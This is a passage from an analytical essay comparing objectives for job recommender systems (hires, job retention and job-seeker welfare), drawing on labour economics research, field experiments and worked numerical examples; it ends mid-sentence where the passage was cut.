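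The result depends on how the platform can charge users. *Optimal Platforms for Search and Matching* (2025) concludes that a revenue-maximizing platform never deliberately mismatches users. In that model, the platform can set different prices for different types of user, so it can earn more from good matches than from delaying them.

Competition may help, but it doesn't guarantee good matching. *Price of Anarchy in Algorithmic Matching of Romantic Partners* (2019) reports laboratory experiments in which competition among dating sites brought the sites' interests closer to their users'. In the theoretical model of *Matchmaker competition and technology provision* (Wu, Zhang and Padmanabhan, 2018), even competing matchmakers may choose ineffective technology when customers are patient.

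These are mostly models, and none of them shows that a real job platform delays matches. The closest evidence comes from a market for short-term remote work. *How Do Intermediaries Shape Labor Market Efficiency?* (Haanwinckel, Sahni and Waisman, 2025) reports an experiment with 465,000 employers, half of whom saw workers with paid memberships at the top of their search results. Those employers clicked more on paying workers but did not hire more of them, and they hired fewer non-paying workers. The share of employers who hired anyone fell from 29.3 to about 29.0 percent, a relative drop of 0.9 percent.

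That platform was selling prominence, not prolonging anyone's search, but its experiment shows that moving paying workers up the list can reduce hires. In the researchers' model, a platform may do this anyway, because membership fees can make up for lost fees on matches. The experiment is also relevant to the Wantedly result, because both platforms moved some candidates up for reasons other than their chance of a match. Detecting a 0.9 percent fall took hundreds of thousands of employers, so Wantedly's test, with about 6,000 recruiters, may have been too small to detect a similar one.

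Wantedly earns most of its money from employers, who pay 60,000 to 220,000 yen a month for a subscription, while job seekers can register for free. So Wantedly doesn't directly profit when a job seeker keeps searching, but it needs enough active users to make the subscription worth buying. A hire removes one of those users and brings in no fee, though it also gives the employer a reason to renew.

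This makes employers' decisions more important to revenue than job seekers' logins. Wantedly's third-quarter results presentation, *2026年8月期 Q3決算説明* (2026), links a 10 percent year-over-year fall in revenue to fewer new orders from companies. Ute and colleagues also note that company retention is tied more directly to revenue, and plan to include it in later work.

### Users who come back

Supporters of retention can reply that people don't have to stop using a platform after a hire. Recruiters on Wantedly can write to passive candidates, people who aren't looking for a job but might consider a good offer. Someone who found a job through the site may keep a profile there and return a few years later. Employers also come back when they have new vacancies. ZipRecruiter, a US job site, tells investors that its future success depends partly on employers renewing or upgrading their subscriptions.

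The reply is strongest for employers and for short-term work, where people need a new job every few weeks. It is weaker for job seekers who want a permanent position, because a bad match brings them back sooner than a good one. In *Search, Matching, and Online Platforms*, Antler, Bird and Fershtman (2024) model users who leave the platform with a partner, gradually learn how well they fit, and pay to return if the match disappoints them. The platform profits from making search faster but loses money from better information about fit, because well-matched people don't return. Their main example is dating, but they argue that the analysis also applies to the labor market.

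A platform therefore needs to know why people left, which neither logins nor later returns can show. Dechant, Spann and Becker (2019), in *Positive Customer Churn*, call it "positive churn" when customers leave because the service worked. They studied it in online dating by combining survey answers with behavioral records for 1,369 customers. The analytics company Mixpanel makes a similar point in its blog post *Hinge’s “good churn” connects 50,000 dates a week*, which says that success for dating apps often means getting people off their phones.

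A job platform could do something similar by asking users who stop logging in whether they found a job or are still looking. The useful measure would be

discouraged exit rate = people who left the site while still looking for a job / people who were looking at the start

In the example with 1,000 job seekers, the discouraged exit rate is 15 percent for the ranking that produced 50 jobs and 13 percent for the one that produced 90, so it correctly favors the second ranking. The platform should also report how many people left with a job, since a site could lower the discouraged exit rate by keeping people hopeful for longer.

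Not everyone will answer, and people who gave up may be the least willing to. The platform could follow up more persistently with a random sample of those who don't respond, and check some answers against profile updates that show a new employer. It could then train the recommender on the answers. If MRet's curve measured the chance that a user has not given up, instead of the chance of another login, getting hired would no longer count against a match.

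## The case for jobs that last

Supporters of job retention want the ranking to favor vacancies where the person hired is likely to stay for, say, 90 days or a year. Asking departing users whether they found a job doesn't show whether the job lasted.

Employers benefit when workers stay, because each time someone leaves they have to advertise, interview and train again. *Employee Turnover Prediction* (Liu and Ge, 2025) cites an estimate of about $15,000 per departure. Low-paid jobs probably cost less to refill, but employers refill them more often. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms whose staff did simple service work, similar to data entry or call-center work. Among workers who had left, the median stay was 99 days. Every firm paid for initial training, which lasted from a week or two to a couple of months. If training takes four weeks, a worker who stays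 99 days spends more than a quarter of that time in training.

Workers in jobs that last gain a steady income and keep using what they have learned. Some skills are worth most to the current employer, such as knowing its software, its customers and whom to ask when something breaks. Someone who moves to another firm can no longer use some of that knowledge. Mincer and Jovanovic (1979) argued in *Labor Mobility and Wages* that differences in these firm-specific skills help explain why some people change jobs more than others, and how pay and tenure are related.

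An employer saves on training whenever a worker stays, whatever the reason, but the worker benefits from staying only if the job is better than the alternatives.

### Why a long stay can indicate a good match

The economist Boyan Jovanovic gave the standard explanation in *Job Matching and the Theory of Turnover* (1979). In his theory, a worker's productivity depends on the particular pairing of worker and job, and nobody knows it in advance. The worker and the employer learn it gradually from how the work goes. If the work goes badly for long enough, the worker leaves and tries somewhere else.

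A simplified version shows how the learning works. Suppose output varies from month to month, partly because of the match and partly by luck. After *n* months, the best estimate of the match is

estimate = average of all matches + *n* / (*n* + *k*) × (this worker's average output − average of all matches)

where *k* is the variance due to luck in one month divided by the variance in true match quality. When luck matters a lot, *k* is large and the estimate moves slowly.

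Suppose the average match produces 100, *k* is 4, and a worker leaves once the estimate falls below 85. If a worker produces 60 every month, the estimate is 92 after one month, 86.7 after two and 82.9 after three. The worker leaves after the third month because the first two months don't provide enough evidence to bring the estimate below 85.

Gorry (2008) describes a pattern in which the risk of leaving a job rises at first and then falls the longer a worker stays. Few people leave at the beginning because they don't yet know whether the job suits them. Later, most of the poor matches have ended, and most of the remaining workers are well matched. A long stay is therefore evidence of a good match, even if nobody measured how good it was.

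But the cutoff of 85 depends on what else the worker could do. In a town with only one employer, it might be 60, and the same worker would never leave, because the estimate would approach 60 without falling below it. Tenure indicates how good a match is *compared with the worker's alternatives*.

### Hiring that makes jobs last longer

Two large studies measured how long people stayed in their jobs after employers changed the way they selected workers. Neither tested a recommender, but both are relevant to whether better selection can help people stay longer.

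Hoffman and colleagues studied an online test of skills, personality and job fit that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Hiring managers could follow the rating or ignore it. The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it while accounting for differences between locations and hiring dates. The data covered nearly 266,000 hires, about a third of them made after testing began.

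Workers hired with the test stayed about 25 percent longer. The share who stayed at least six months rose by 6 percentage points, and the share who stayed at least a year rose by 7.5. The firms had chosen to buy the test, so other firms might gain less.

Managers who more often overruled the test hired people who left sooner, and locations where managers often did so gained less from testing. A recommender that ranks candidates for recruiters would have the same problem, since recruiters can ignore the ranking. Hoffman and colleagues also checked whether these managers were accepting shorter tenure from their hires in exchange for higher productivity. They found no sign of this among the quarter of hires with data on output per hour.

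The other study, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), was a randomized experiment on job interviews, run with a recruitment firm filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. Some applicants spoke to a human recruiter, others spoke to an AI voice agent that followed the same interview guide, and a third group could choose between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision.

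| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 13,557 | 40,103 |
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still in the job after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |
| Share of starters still there after a month | 82.0% | 81.9% |

The first three outcomes rose by 12, 18 and 17 percent. The last row, calculated from the researchers' counts, shows that people who started after an AI interview were no more likely to last a month than people who started after a human one. More people lasted a month after AI interviews because more people started jobs.

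The paper behind Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports a 6 percent gain in retention among everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never started work. The article describes it as a gain among people who accepted and started. The whole gain comes from more of the AI group starting work, 73 percent compared with 69. That still benefits employers, who often lose people between the offer and the first day.

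Jabarian has since said in Chicago Booth Review's *AI Job Interviews Lead to Better Outcomes* that the retention gain lasts for up to four months and doesn't lower productivity. The evidence on productivity is more limited than the evidence on retention because only some of the hires had performance records (*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, 2026). Even this much follow-up is unusual. *Better Together* (2025), another experiment with AI interviews, had LinkedIn profiles from five months later but no data on retention after hiring.

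Jabarian and Henkel's experiment shows that a change in selection can raise both the number of hires and the number of lasting hires. A team that counted either hires or one-month stays would have adopted the AI interviewer. Hoffman and colleagues show that testing can lengthen stays, but they did not estimate whether it changed the number of hires.

Over several years, longer stays should reduce hiring. An employer with 100 positions and an average stay of six months makes about 200 hires a year. If the average stay lengthens by 25 percent, the employer needs only 160. A job platform that caused this change would report 20 percent fewer hires at that employer, although just as many people would be in work.

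### Putting tenure into a ranking

The simplest way to include tenure is to multiply two predictions:

score = P(hire) × P(still in the job after *T* months, given a hire)

The first factor is the chance that showing the vacancy leads to a hire. Leaving it out would favor jobs that people never quit but hardly anyone gets. The second factor can come from a proportional hazards model, a standard statistical tool for predicting when something will happen. For job tenure, it takes the form

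leaving rate in month *t* = baseline rate in month *t* × adjustment for this worker and this job

P(still in the job after *T* months) = exp(−sum of the leaving rates for months 1 to *T*)

The baseline can rise and then fall, as Jovanovic's theory predicts. An adjustment of 2 means that the worker is twice as likely as average to leave in any given month. (Workers who haven't left yet need special treatment, since their final tenure is unknown.)

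*Is it time for a career switch?* (2013), an early use of this kind of model, estimates from LinkedIn data when a member is likely to change jobs, so that a site can recommend vacancies at the right time. Software engineers, for example, took an average of two years to become senior software engineers. In tests on job applications from more than 140 industries, the model improved predictions of when people would decide to move. To rank vacancies by retention, a site has to predict how long a member will stay in the next job, rather than when they will leave the current one.

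The choice of *T* can change the ranking completely. The table below uses the invented vacancies from the beginning. A fills quickly but loses people, B is by far the best job for the worker, and C keeps people who have nowhere else to go. The table assumes that people leave each job at a constant rate.

| Workers still in the job, per 1,000 recommendations | Vacancy A | Vacancy B | Vacancy C |
|---|---|---|---|
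| After 1 month | 17.8 | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| After 3 months | 14.1 | 8.2 | 8.8 |
| After 6 months | 10.0 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| After 12 months | 5.0 | 6.3 | 8.1 |
| After 24 months | 1.3 | 4.4 | 7.3 |

A ranks first for periods shorter than about seven and a half months, and C ranks first for longer ones. B never ranks first because it produces as many hires as C, and C's hires always stay longer.

Liu and Ge used the career histories of about 87,000 information technology workers from a large professional networking site to predict who would change employers within six months. Given one person who left and one who stayed, their model rated the leaver the higher risk 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. It did much better with the people it rated most likely to leave. Of the top 30, 24 left, while only 7 percent of the whole group did.

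Liu and Ge propose a use for recruiters that is quite different from a retention ranking. They write that recruiters mostly search for people whose qualifications match the job, and suggest that recruiters could save time by concentrating on those who are also likely to change jobs soon. Recruiting these people may lead them to leave their current jobs sooner, so the same prediction can shorten tenure as well as lengthen it.

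### A hiring platform that predicts 90-day retention

A platform in Mexico, described in *Learning about Markets from Models* (Alidaee, Khanna and Koning, 2026), already uses predicted retention to screen applicants for employers, though it does not recommend vacancies. Applicants answer 42 questions through a WhatsApp chatbot, rating their agreement with statements about traits such as collaboration, emotional control and following rules. Each employer first gives the questionnaire to people it has hired in its usual way and records who is still there after 90 days. The platform then trains a separate model for each employer and uses it to score new applicants.

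The researchers examined three large employers: a consumer goods company, a chain of coffeehouses and a clothing retailer. Given pairs of workers in which one stayed and one left, each employer's model correctly identified the one who stayed in at least 85 percent of pairs. When applied to workers at the other two employers, the same model did no better than chance. A trait that raised predicted retention at one employer could lower it at another.

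This is what we would expect from Jovanovic's theory, and it makes a retention-based recommender more attractive. If leaving depends on the pairing of worker and job, a recommender can send people to jobs where they are likely to stay, whereas if some people left every job quickly, predicting tenure would mostly identify workers for employers to avoid.

To estimate the benefit, Alidaee and colleagues scored 172,242 applications with all three models and compared each applicant's highest score with their score at the employer they had applied to. Moving to the employer where they scored highest raised predicted 90-day retention by 26.9 percentage points for the fifth of applicants with the highest average trait scores, and by 16.4 points for the bottom fifth. Some employers kept more of their workers in general, and adjusting for this reduced the gains to about 20 and 14 points.

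These are predictions, and nobody redirected applicants to test them. They are probably too high, because choosing the best of three imperfect estimates tends to select an overestimate. The models also learned from people employers had hired, who may differ from the much larger group that applied. Redirecting a random sample of applicants would show how much of the gain is real.

### Leaving for a better job

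Workers often benefit from leaving a job. *Job Mobility and the Careers of Young Men* (Topel and Ward, 1992) found that a typical young man in the United States worked for seven employers in his first ten years in the labor market. Raises that came with job changes made up at least a third of his wage growth in those years.

Their results show that it would be a mistake to treat every departure as a failure, though they don't mean that every job change raises pay, since people tend to move when they have a better offer. The worker in the example, who produces 60 in a job where the average is 100, is right to leave after three months. Someone in a good job may also be right to leave for a better one.

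A badly designed retention target could make it harder for workers to move to better jobs. Suppose a platform scores its recommender on whether hires stay for a year. It could raise that score by no longer showing attractive vacancies to people who have recently started work. Workers who might have moved up would then stay in their current jobs, and the platform would report better retention.

One solution is to count months in work with any employer, so that moving directly from one job to another doesn't lower the score. A Swiss trial did something similar with refugees. In *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026) tested an algorithm that recommended a canton for each refugee case, which could be an individual or a family. It tried to maximize predicted employment while keeping each canton's quota fixed.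 Half of the 2,000 cases received its recommendation, and the rest received a random one that followed the same kind of quota. Placement officers didn't know which recommendations were random.

Over three years, adults in the control group were employed for 22.3 percent of months, and the algorithm raised this by 2.2 percentage points. By the end of the third year, the share of cases with at least one adult in work was 5.2 points higher than the control group's 47.7 percent. The trial matched people with places rather than vacancies, but it shows that matching on predicted employment can increase the time people spend in work. These measures include work for any employer, so a person could have changed employers several times and still counted as a success.

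However, counting months in work doesn't distinguish good jobs from bad ones. A worker who moves from one poor job to another without a gap scores as well as one who moves to a better job.

### Staying because there is nowhere else to go

The employer's interest in tenure can conflict with the worker's. According to job embeddedness theory, on which Liu and Ge base their model, people stay because of their ties to others, because the job suits them, and because leaving would mean giving up too much. Only the second reason is about how well the job fits. A worker may stay in a poor job to keep health insurance or a visa, or because a partner can't move.

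Hoffman and colleagues consider another possible explanation for some of their results, that managers at unattractive locations might avoid retraining costs by deliberately choosing applicants with worse alternatives, who are less likely to quit. They find little support for it. But a recommender trained on tenure could learn the same strategy without anyone intending it. Tenure data shows how long workers stay with an employer, but not whether they stay because they are content or because they lack better options.

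Data on pay and working conditions could help show whether people stay in a job because it is good or for other reasons. If people stay at an employer that pays less than others nearby for the same work, their tenure is weak evidence of a good job. The proper correction is to weight time in a job by its surplus, meaning how much better off the worker is there than in their best alternative. The case for optimizing the job seeker's welfare starts from this correction.

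### Who looks likely to leave

Hiring by predicted tenure can also put some groups of workers at a disadvantage. Barocas and Selbst (2016) point out in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* that if members of a protected group leave jobs at a higher rate, this practice will give them fewer opportunities, even if they would do the work just as well.

In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, about 59 percent of the workers who left did so by choice, mainly to take another job, return to education or look after children or other family. Excessive absence was one of the main reasons employers dismissed the rest. A model trained on records of who stayed and who left is therefore likely to give lower scores to carers and to people whose health sometimes keeps them at home. It may also give lower scores to younger people, who were more likely to change employers in surveys cited by *On Analyzing Job Hop Behavior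 and Talent Flow Networks* (2017).

Commuting distance can help predict retention, but using it to choose applicants can introduce racial bias. In 2016, the US Federal Trade Commission described a company that had found that employees who lived closer to work stayed longer. Another company left distance out of its hiring algorithm because neighborhoods differ in their racial makeup. Recruiters also consider distance without an algorithm. In Chicago Booth Review's *Are AI Interviews Better?* (2025), Jabarian said that interviewers try to judge whether applicants will stay and may ask about living far from the job. Some interviews in the experiment ended early because the applicant lived too far away.

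Removing sensitive information from the model helps only to a degree. Liu and Ge's model includes each person's location and a guess at their gender from their first name, and a hiring platform could easily leave out both. The Mexican models don't use gender, age or education. But someone with a mental illness may still score low on a question about emotional control, and answers about commitment to work may differ between people with and without children.

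The danger depends on whether the system is ranking vacancies for a job seeker or candidates for a recruiter. When it ranks vacancies for one person, a prediction that they will leave a job can't place them below anyone else, and distance is useful because a long commute is hard on the worker. When it ranks candidates, the same prediction can move someone down the list. Suppose two candidates are equally good and equally likely to get the job, but one cares for a parent and has a predicted one-year retention of 65 percent, compared with 80 percent for the other. The carer's score is 19 percent lower, which may keep them off the first page. If the recruiter reads no further, the platform will never find out whether the prediction was wrong.

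It would be safer to use tenure only when ranking vacancies for job seekers, or to use an employer's overall turnover in place of a prediction about each candidate. The second option, however, discards the information about fit that made the Mexican models accurate.

A platform can also respond to a low retention prediction by offering the worker training instead of placing the match lower on a list. Tran, Le and colleagues (2022), in *What is the most effective intervention to increase job retention*, study employment services for disabled people. They recommend which skill a worker should improve, and to what level, to stay in a job as long as possible.

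### Would a 90-day target avoid these problems?

Supporters of retention can answer many of these objections by measuring it over a short period, such as 90 days. They argue that few people find a much better job in that time, and few stay that long in a job they hate merely because changing jobs is difficult. Leaving that early usually means something was wrong with the match, so a recommender that reduces early departures helps both workers and employers.

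This argument has some merit. In the table of invented vacancies, C leads B by only 8.8 to 8.2 after three months, but by 8.1 to 6.3 after a year. Measuring over a short period gives much less credit for keeping people who can't leave. It also gives the platform little reason to hold back someone who wants to move on after two years.

But A leads both of them easily at three months, with 14.1. Measuring retention was supposed to correct the way counting hires favors jobs with high turnover, but three months is too short to do that. A would do worse if most of its departures came in the first few weeks, but most departures came later in the firms that Hoffman and colleagues studied. About one worker in six left after only a month, and the median tenure of those who eventually left was 99 days, so a little over half of them would have passed a 90-day test.

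In the same study, good selection did more than prevent early departures, and much of its benefit came well after day 90. The reported gains imply that about 46 percent of workers hired without the test stayed six months and 33 percent stayed a year, compared with about 52 and 40 percent of those hired with it. Among workers who reached six months, roughly 77 percent of those hired with the test completed a year, compared with 71 percent of those hired without it. These last two figures are approximate because the six-month and one-year milestones cover slightly different groups of workers. In the Swiss trial, employment in the two groups was almost the same throughout the first year.

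Not all early departures result from bad matches. If a parent leaves in the second month because childcare fell through, a retention measure counts that the same as a departure by someone who was wrong for the job, so measuring retention over a shorter period does little for carers.

A 90-day retention rate is more useful as a warning than as a target. If far more people leave one employer within three months than leave similar employers nearby, the recommender can rank that employer's vacancies lower, or the platform can ask the people who left what happened. Rewarding each further month of retention is harder to justify without knowing whether the workers who stayed were glad to be there.

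## The case for the job seeker's welfare

Ranking vacancies by the surplus a job seeker can expect from seeing them accounts for both how good each job is and the chance of getting it. But platforms record clicks, applications and hires, not surplus, so they have to infer surplus from what people do.

### What people do and what they want

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2023) names this difficulty. In an inversion problem, the goal depends on a state of mind, such as a preference, that nobody records and researchers must infer from behavior. The paper's example is an imaginary smart pantry that restocks a kitchen according to what its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos and has always coped by buying small bags. Because the data show that the owner finishes every bag, the pantry orders larger ones. The pantry predicts the owner's eating very well, but the owner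 eats more Doritos than they want to.

More data wouldn't help, because it would only improve the prediction of how many Doritos the owner will eat. Balancing several objectives wouldn't help either if none of them measures what the owner wants.

Similarly, an audit of Facebook found that American users' feeds ranked posts by friends of another race lower, although users said they valued those posts equally. Facebook's suggestions of new friends did not show this pattern. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's explanation is that people scroll through a feed without much thought but consider whom to add as a friend. The same reasoning supports LinkedIn's choice to train a model on applications instead of clicks. A site could also ask a small sample of users what they want, learn how their answers relate to their behavior, and apply the result to everyone else.

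In these examples, people act against their own wishes. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *Human bias in algorithm design*, likewise blame psychological biases for the gap between behavior and preferences. Bied and colleagues show that a recommender faces an inversion problem even when job seekers make no mistakes. An application shows that someone thinks a job is worth applying for, but not how much they would gain from it, since someone who would slightly prefer the job and someone who would love it each send one application.

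### From the decision to apply to a welfare score

In their model, a job seeker comes across vacancies one at a time and decides whether to apply to each. A job gives the job seeker a utility, or overall benefit, of *U* + *ε* per month. *U* can be predicted from the characteristics of the job seeker and the job, and *ε* is personal taste, which only the job seeker knows. An application succeeds with probability *p*. Applying takes time and effort, which reduces the job seeker's utility by *k*, and the hurt of a rejection reduces it by a further *R*. Jobs end at a rate *q*, and the job seeker discounts the future at a rate *r*. Continuing to search has a total value *V*₀, equivalent to receiving *rV*₀ every month.

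Getting the job is worth

value of a hire = (*U* + *ε* − *rV*₀) / (*r* + *q*)

The numerator is the monthly surplus, and dividing it by *r* + *q* turns it into a total over the life of the job. If *r* + *q* is 0.02 per month, each euro of monthly surplus adds 50 euros to that total.

The job seeker applies if *p* times this value exceeds the expected cost, *k* + (1 − *p*)*R*. Rearranging gives the reservation utility, the lowest utility at which applying is worthwhile:

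*U*\*(*p*) = *rV*₀ + (*r* + *q*) × [*k* + (1 − *p*)*R*] / *p*

Suppose searching is worth 1,500 euros a month to a job seeker, and each application and each rejection costs the equivalent of 50 euros. If an application has a 10 percent chance of success, the job must be worth at least 1,519 euros a month to justify applying. If the chance is half a percent, the job must be worth at least 1,899 euros a month, because the job seeker can expect to make about 200 applications for each success.

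Bied and colleagues define a vacancy's surplus as Δ = *U* − *U*\*(*p*). This is slightly stricter than the monthly surplus because it also subtracts the expected trouble of applying. The job seeker applies when Δ + *ε* is above zero.

The platform can't see *ε*, so it has to average over the possible tastes. For each taste, showing the vacancy produces a gain proportional to *p* × (Δ + *ε*) if the person applies and zero if not. The researchers assume that tastes follow a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one. With σ as the spread of tastes, this gives

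chance of applying: *p*ₐ = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

average gain = *p* × σ × log(1 + e^(Δ/σ)) / (*r* + *q*)

The first equation implies that 1 + e^(Δ/σ) equals 1 / (1 − *p*ₐ). Substituting this into the second, and dropping σ and *r* + *q* because they are the same for every vacancy, leaves

welfare score = *p* × [−log(1 − *p*ₐ)]

So a platform can rank vacancies by welfare without measuring utility directly. It only has to predict who will apply and whose applications will succeed. Showing the ten highest-scoring vacancies then gives the largest total gain.

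### When welfare and the chance of a hire disagree

The chance that showing a vacancy leads to a hire is *p* × *p*ₐ. The welfare score equals that chance multiplied by −log(1 − *p*ₐ) / *p*ₐ, a factor that rises with the chance of applying. The table shows four invented vacancies.

| | Vacancy D | Vacancy E | Vacancy F | Vacancy G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an application succeeds (*p*) | 10% | 5.5% | 2% | 6% |
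| Chance of applying (*p*ₐ) | 50% | 90% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Chance of a hire | 5% | 4.95% | 0.020% | 0.048% |
| Welfare score | 0.069 | 0.127 | 0.00020 | 0.00048 |

Ranking jobs by the chance of a hire puts D just ahead of E, but E's welfare score is 83 percent higher. Nine out of ten people would apply for E, so most of them must like it a good deal more than they would need to in order to apply. Half the people don't think D is worth applying for, and many of the others think it is only just worth it.

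F and G have application rates closer to those of real recommendations. When fewer than 1 percent of people apply, the extra factor lies between 1 and 1.005, so ranking by welfare and ranking by the chance of a hire almost always give the same order. Ranking by applications is riskier because it puts F first, even though showing G is worth more than twice as much to the job seeker.

These figures depend partly on the logistic curve, and the experiments can't reveal the true distribution of tastes. With a normal curve, E still leads D by 83 percent. But the extra factor is then about 22 percent larger at a 1 percent chance of applying than at 0.1 percent, so the two rankings agree less closely when applications are rare.

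### Two experiments in France

Before running any field tests, Alfonso Naya, Bied and colleagues (2021), in *Designing labor market recommender systems*, examined what job seekers would give up if a system ranked vacancies only by the chance that an application would succeed. They used past data on 60,299 people looking for work in transport and logistics. The typical job seeker would have needed 12 applications for an even chance of being hired with this ranking, compared with 54 with a ranking based on stated criteria. But the team concluded that "the algorithm does not seem to perform miracles," since the recommended jobs usually paid less than the job seeker had asked for and often came with a shorter contract.

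Multiplying the two scores worked much better, keeping about four fifths of the gain in the chance of success with less than a fifth of the loss on stated criteria. Many of the recommended jobs still paid too little, partly because pay had a small weight in the criteria score.

The first field experiment, in March 2022, tested whether job seekers also respond better to rankings that combine their stated criteria with predicted hiring. The researchers emailed 102,314 people registered with the employment service in one region, and 18,947 took part. Each participant saw vacancies from one of five rankings. One sorted vacancies by stated criteria, and another by the predictions of a neural network trained on hires. The other three took vacancies that ranked highly on either measure, kept the top quarter, half or three quarters by predicted hiring, and sorted those by stated criteria.

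Participants rated their first two vacancies out of 10. The average rating was 4.17 for stated criteria, 4.32 for the hire-trained ranking and 4.41 for the mix that kept the top half. Click rates followed the same order, at 4.2, 4.7 and 4.9 percent. Application rates were about half a percent for all three. The mix clearly beat stated criteria on ratings and clicks, but its lead over the hire-trained ranking could easily be due to chance.

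For the second experiment, in June 2023, the team built Vadore.2, which adds predicted applications and stated criteria to the original network trained on hires. They invited 150,000 people, of whom 30,973 took part, and compared six rankings. The table shows how five of them did relative to stated criteria.

| Ranking | Rating out of 10 | Clicks per 1,000 | Applications per 1,000 | Hires per 10,000 |
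|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on hires, neural network | +0.30 | +7.5 | +0.9 | +0.02 |
| Trained on hires, decision trees | +0.40 | +10.0 | +2.2 | +1.0 |
| Trained on applications | +0.80 | +12.8 | +3.8 | +0.7 |
| Vadore.2 | +0.64 | +11.7 | +2.9 | 0.0 |
| Vadore.2 mixed with stated criteria | +0.58 | +11.4 | +2.2 | +1.1 |

The stated-criteria ranking produced about 3 applications per 1,000 recommendations, and Vadore.2 and the application-trained ranking each produced roughly twice as many. The application-trained ranking also had the highest ratings and the most clicks. Of the two rankings trained only on hires, the one built from decision trees produced more applications, which suggests that the method matters as well as the target.

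Hires were too rare to compare, with a baseline rate of about one per 24,000 recommendations. A test able to detect a 10 percent improvement in hires would need about 38 million recommendations in each half. The baseline rate comes from the results table in Bied and colleagues' paper, which gives 0.42 hires per 10,000 recommendations. The paper's text gives 0.42 per thousand, but that doesn't fit their other results. It would mean that about one application in seven led to a hire, whereas they report success rates of no more than about 7 percent.

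If the experiment's 15 groups were equal in size, the baseline group saw about 20,600 recommendations, so its hire rate is based on a single hire. On the same assumption, the whole experiment produced about 30 hires.

### Estimating welfare from applications

The researchers first checked whether job seekers behave as the model assumes, using 499,200 recommendations pooled from both experiments. The experiments assigned rankings at random, so chance influenced how well the recommended vacancies fitted each person's criteria and how attainable they were. People were more likely to apply when vacancies fitted their criteria better or were more attainable. By the main estimate, raising the criteria score by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, makes an application about a third more likely, though this figure is imprecise. Raising the chance of success from 5 to 6 percent makes an application about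 a quarter more likely.

They then used the second experiment to estimate *p* and *p*ₐ for each recommendation and calculated its welfare score. They fitted the formulas on a random half of the participants, scored the rankings on the other half, and repeated this 500 times. For comparison, they worked out which ten vacancies each person would have seen if the system had ranked all available vacancies by estimated welfare.

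| Ranking | Estimated *p* | Estimated *p*ₐ | Welfare score, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated criteria | 0.43% | 0.25% | 24% |
| Trained on hires, decision trees | 1.14% | 0.49% | 61% |
| Trained on hires, neural network | 1.38% | 0.44% | 63% |
| Vadore.2 mixed with stated criteria | 1.54% | 0.55% | 73% |
| Trained on applications | 1.36% | 0.68% | 83% |
| Vadore.2 | 1.87% | 0.60% | 91% |
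| Best possible | 1.94% | 0.66% | 100% |

Vadore.2 performed nearly four times as well as stated criteria. Ranking by applications also did well, and Bied and colleagues conclude that the inversion problem is real but modest in this setting. They warn that ranking by applications could do much worse where recommendations more strongly affect whether people apply.

The order of the top few is less certain than the table suggests. The estimates of *p* are based on those 30 or so hires, split between two halves, and depend mainly on Vadore.2's predictions. The estimates of *p*ₐ depend mainly on the application-trained ranking's predictions. The "best possible" list uses the same estimates, so it was likely to resemble the two rankings that came closest to it.

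The recorded hires don't support Vadore.2's first place either. The estimates implied about 0.9 more hires per 10,000 recommendations than ranking by stated criteria, but Vadore.2 produced no more. There were so few hires that chance could explain why it fell short of the estimate. The experiments provide good evidence that stated criteria alone make a poor ranking, but much weaker evidence about which alternative is best.

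They also can't show whether any of the rankings helped people find work, because every participant received recommendations and there was no comparison group without them. The researchers recorded nothing after the hire, so they don't know whether the people who got jobs were glad they had.

Their measure of welfare therefore depends on what job seekers believed when they applied. Employers are unlikely to advertise that the manager shouts or that the shift ends after the last bus. Someone who applies only to satisfy a benefits adviser looks the same in the data as someone who wants the job. The kind of inversion problem that Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe recurs here, because the choice does not reflect what the person would want if they knew more or were free to choose.

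The gains will also shrink as job seekers adjust. If good recommendations keep arriving, continuing to search becomes more attractive, and each job is less of an improvement on it. Bied and colleagues give an approximation:

gain after adjusting = initial gain × (*r* + *q*) / (*r* + *q* + *h*)

where *h* is the monthly rate at which vacancies chosen by the recommender lead to hires. If *r* + *q* and *h* are both 0.02, half the gain remains. (The model also leaves out employers' interests and competition among applicants.)

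### When some jobs last longer than others

The model assumes that every job ends at the same rate, which is why *r* + *q* drops out of the welfare score. A three-week harvest job and a permanent post get the same score if people are equally likely to apply and to be hired. The following extension, which is not in Bied and colleagues' paper, gives each vacancy *j* its own rate, *q*ⱼ:

value of a hire = (*U* + *ε* − *rV*₀) / (*r* + *q*ⱼ)

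welfare score = *p* × [−log(1 − *p*ₐ)] / (*r* + *q*ⱼ)

The rest of the derivation is unchanged. Duration now multiplies surplus, so a long stay adds a lot of value in a good job and very little in a poor one.

The platform would have to predict *q*ⱼ separately, because applications provide little information about it. If applying took no effort, people in the model would apply for any job that was better than searching, no matter how long it lasted. Duration affects the decision only because a short job may not be worth the effort of applying.

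The table applies the extension to the three vacancies from the earlier example, with a discount rate of 5 percent a year.

| | Vacancy A | Vacancy B | Vacancy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hires per 1,000 recommendations | 20 | 9 | 9 |
| Surplus per month | 100 | 300 | 20 |
| Share of workers leaving per month (*q*ⱼ) | 11.6% | 3.0% | 0.9% |
| Value of one hire | 835 | 8,852 | 1,545 |
| Value per 1,000 recommendations | about 16,700 | about 79,700 | about 13,900 |

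If all three jobs ended at the same rate, B would be worth only 35 percent more than A. With each job's own rate, B is worth nearly five times as much as A. People stay at C about 13 times as long as at A, yet a hire at C is worth less than twice as much. To match B, C would need a monthly surplus of about 115 instead of 20. C ranks ahead of A if the discount rate is below about 2 percent a year, but B ranks first whatever the discount rate.

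One assumption could overturn this result. The formula treats everyone who leaves a job as going back to searching, but some people move straight to a better job. If *G* is how much better off the average leaver is than someone who has to start searching again, then

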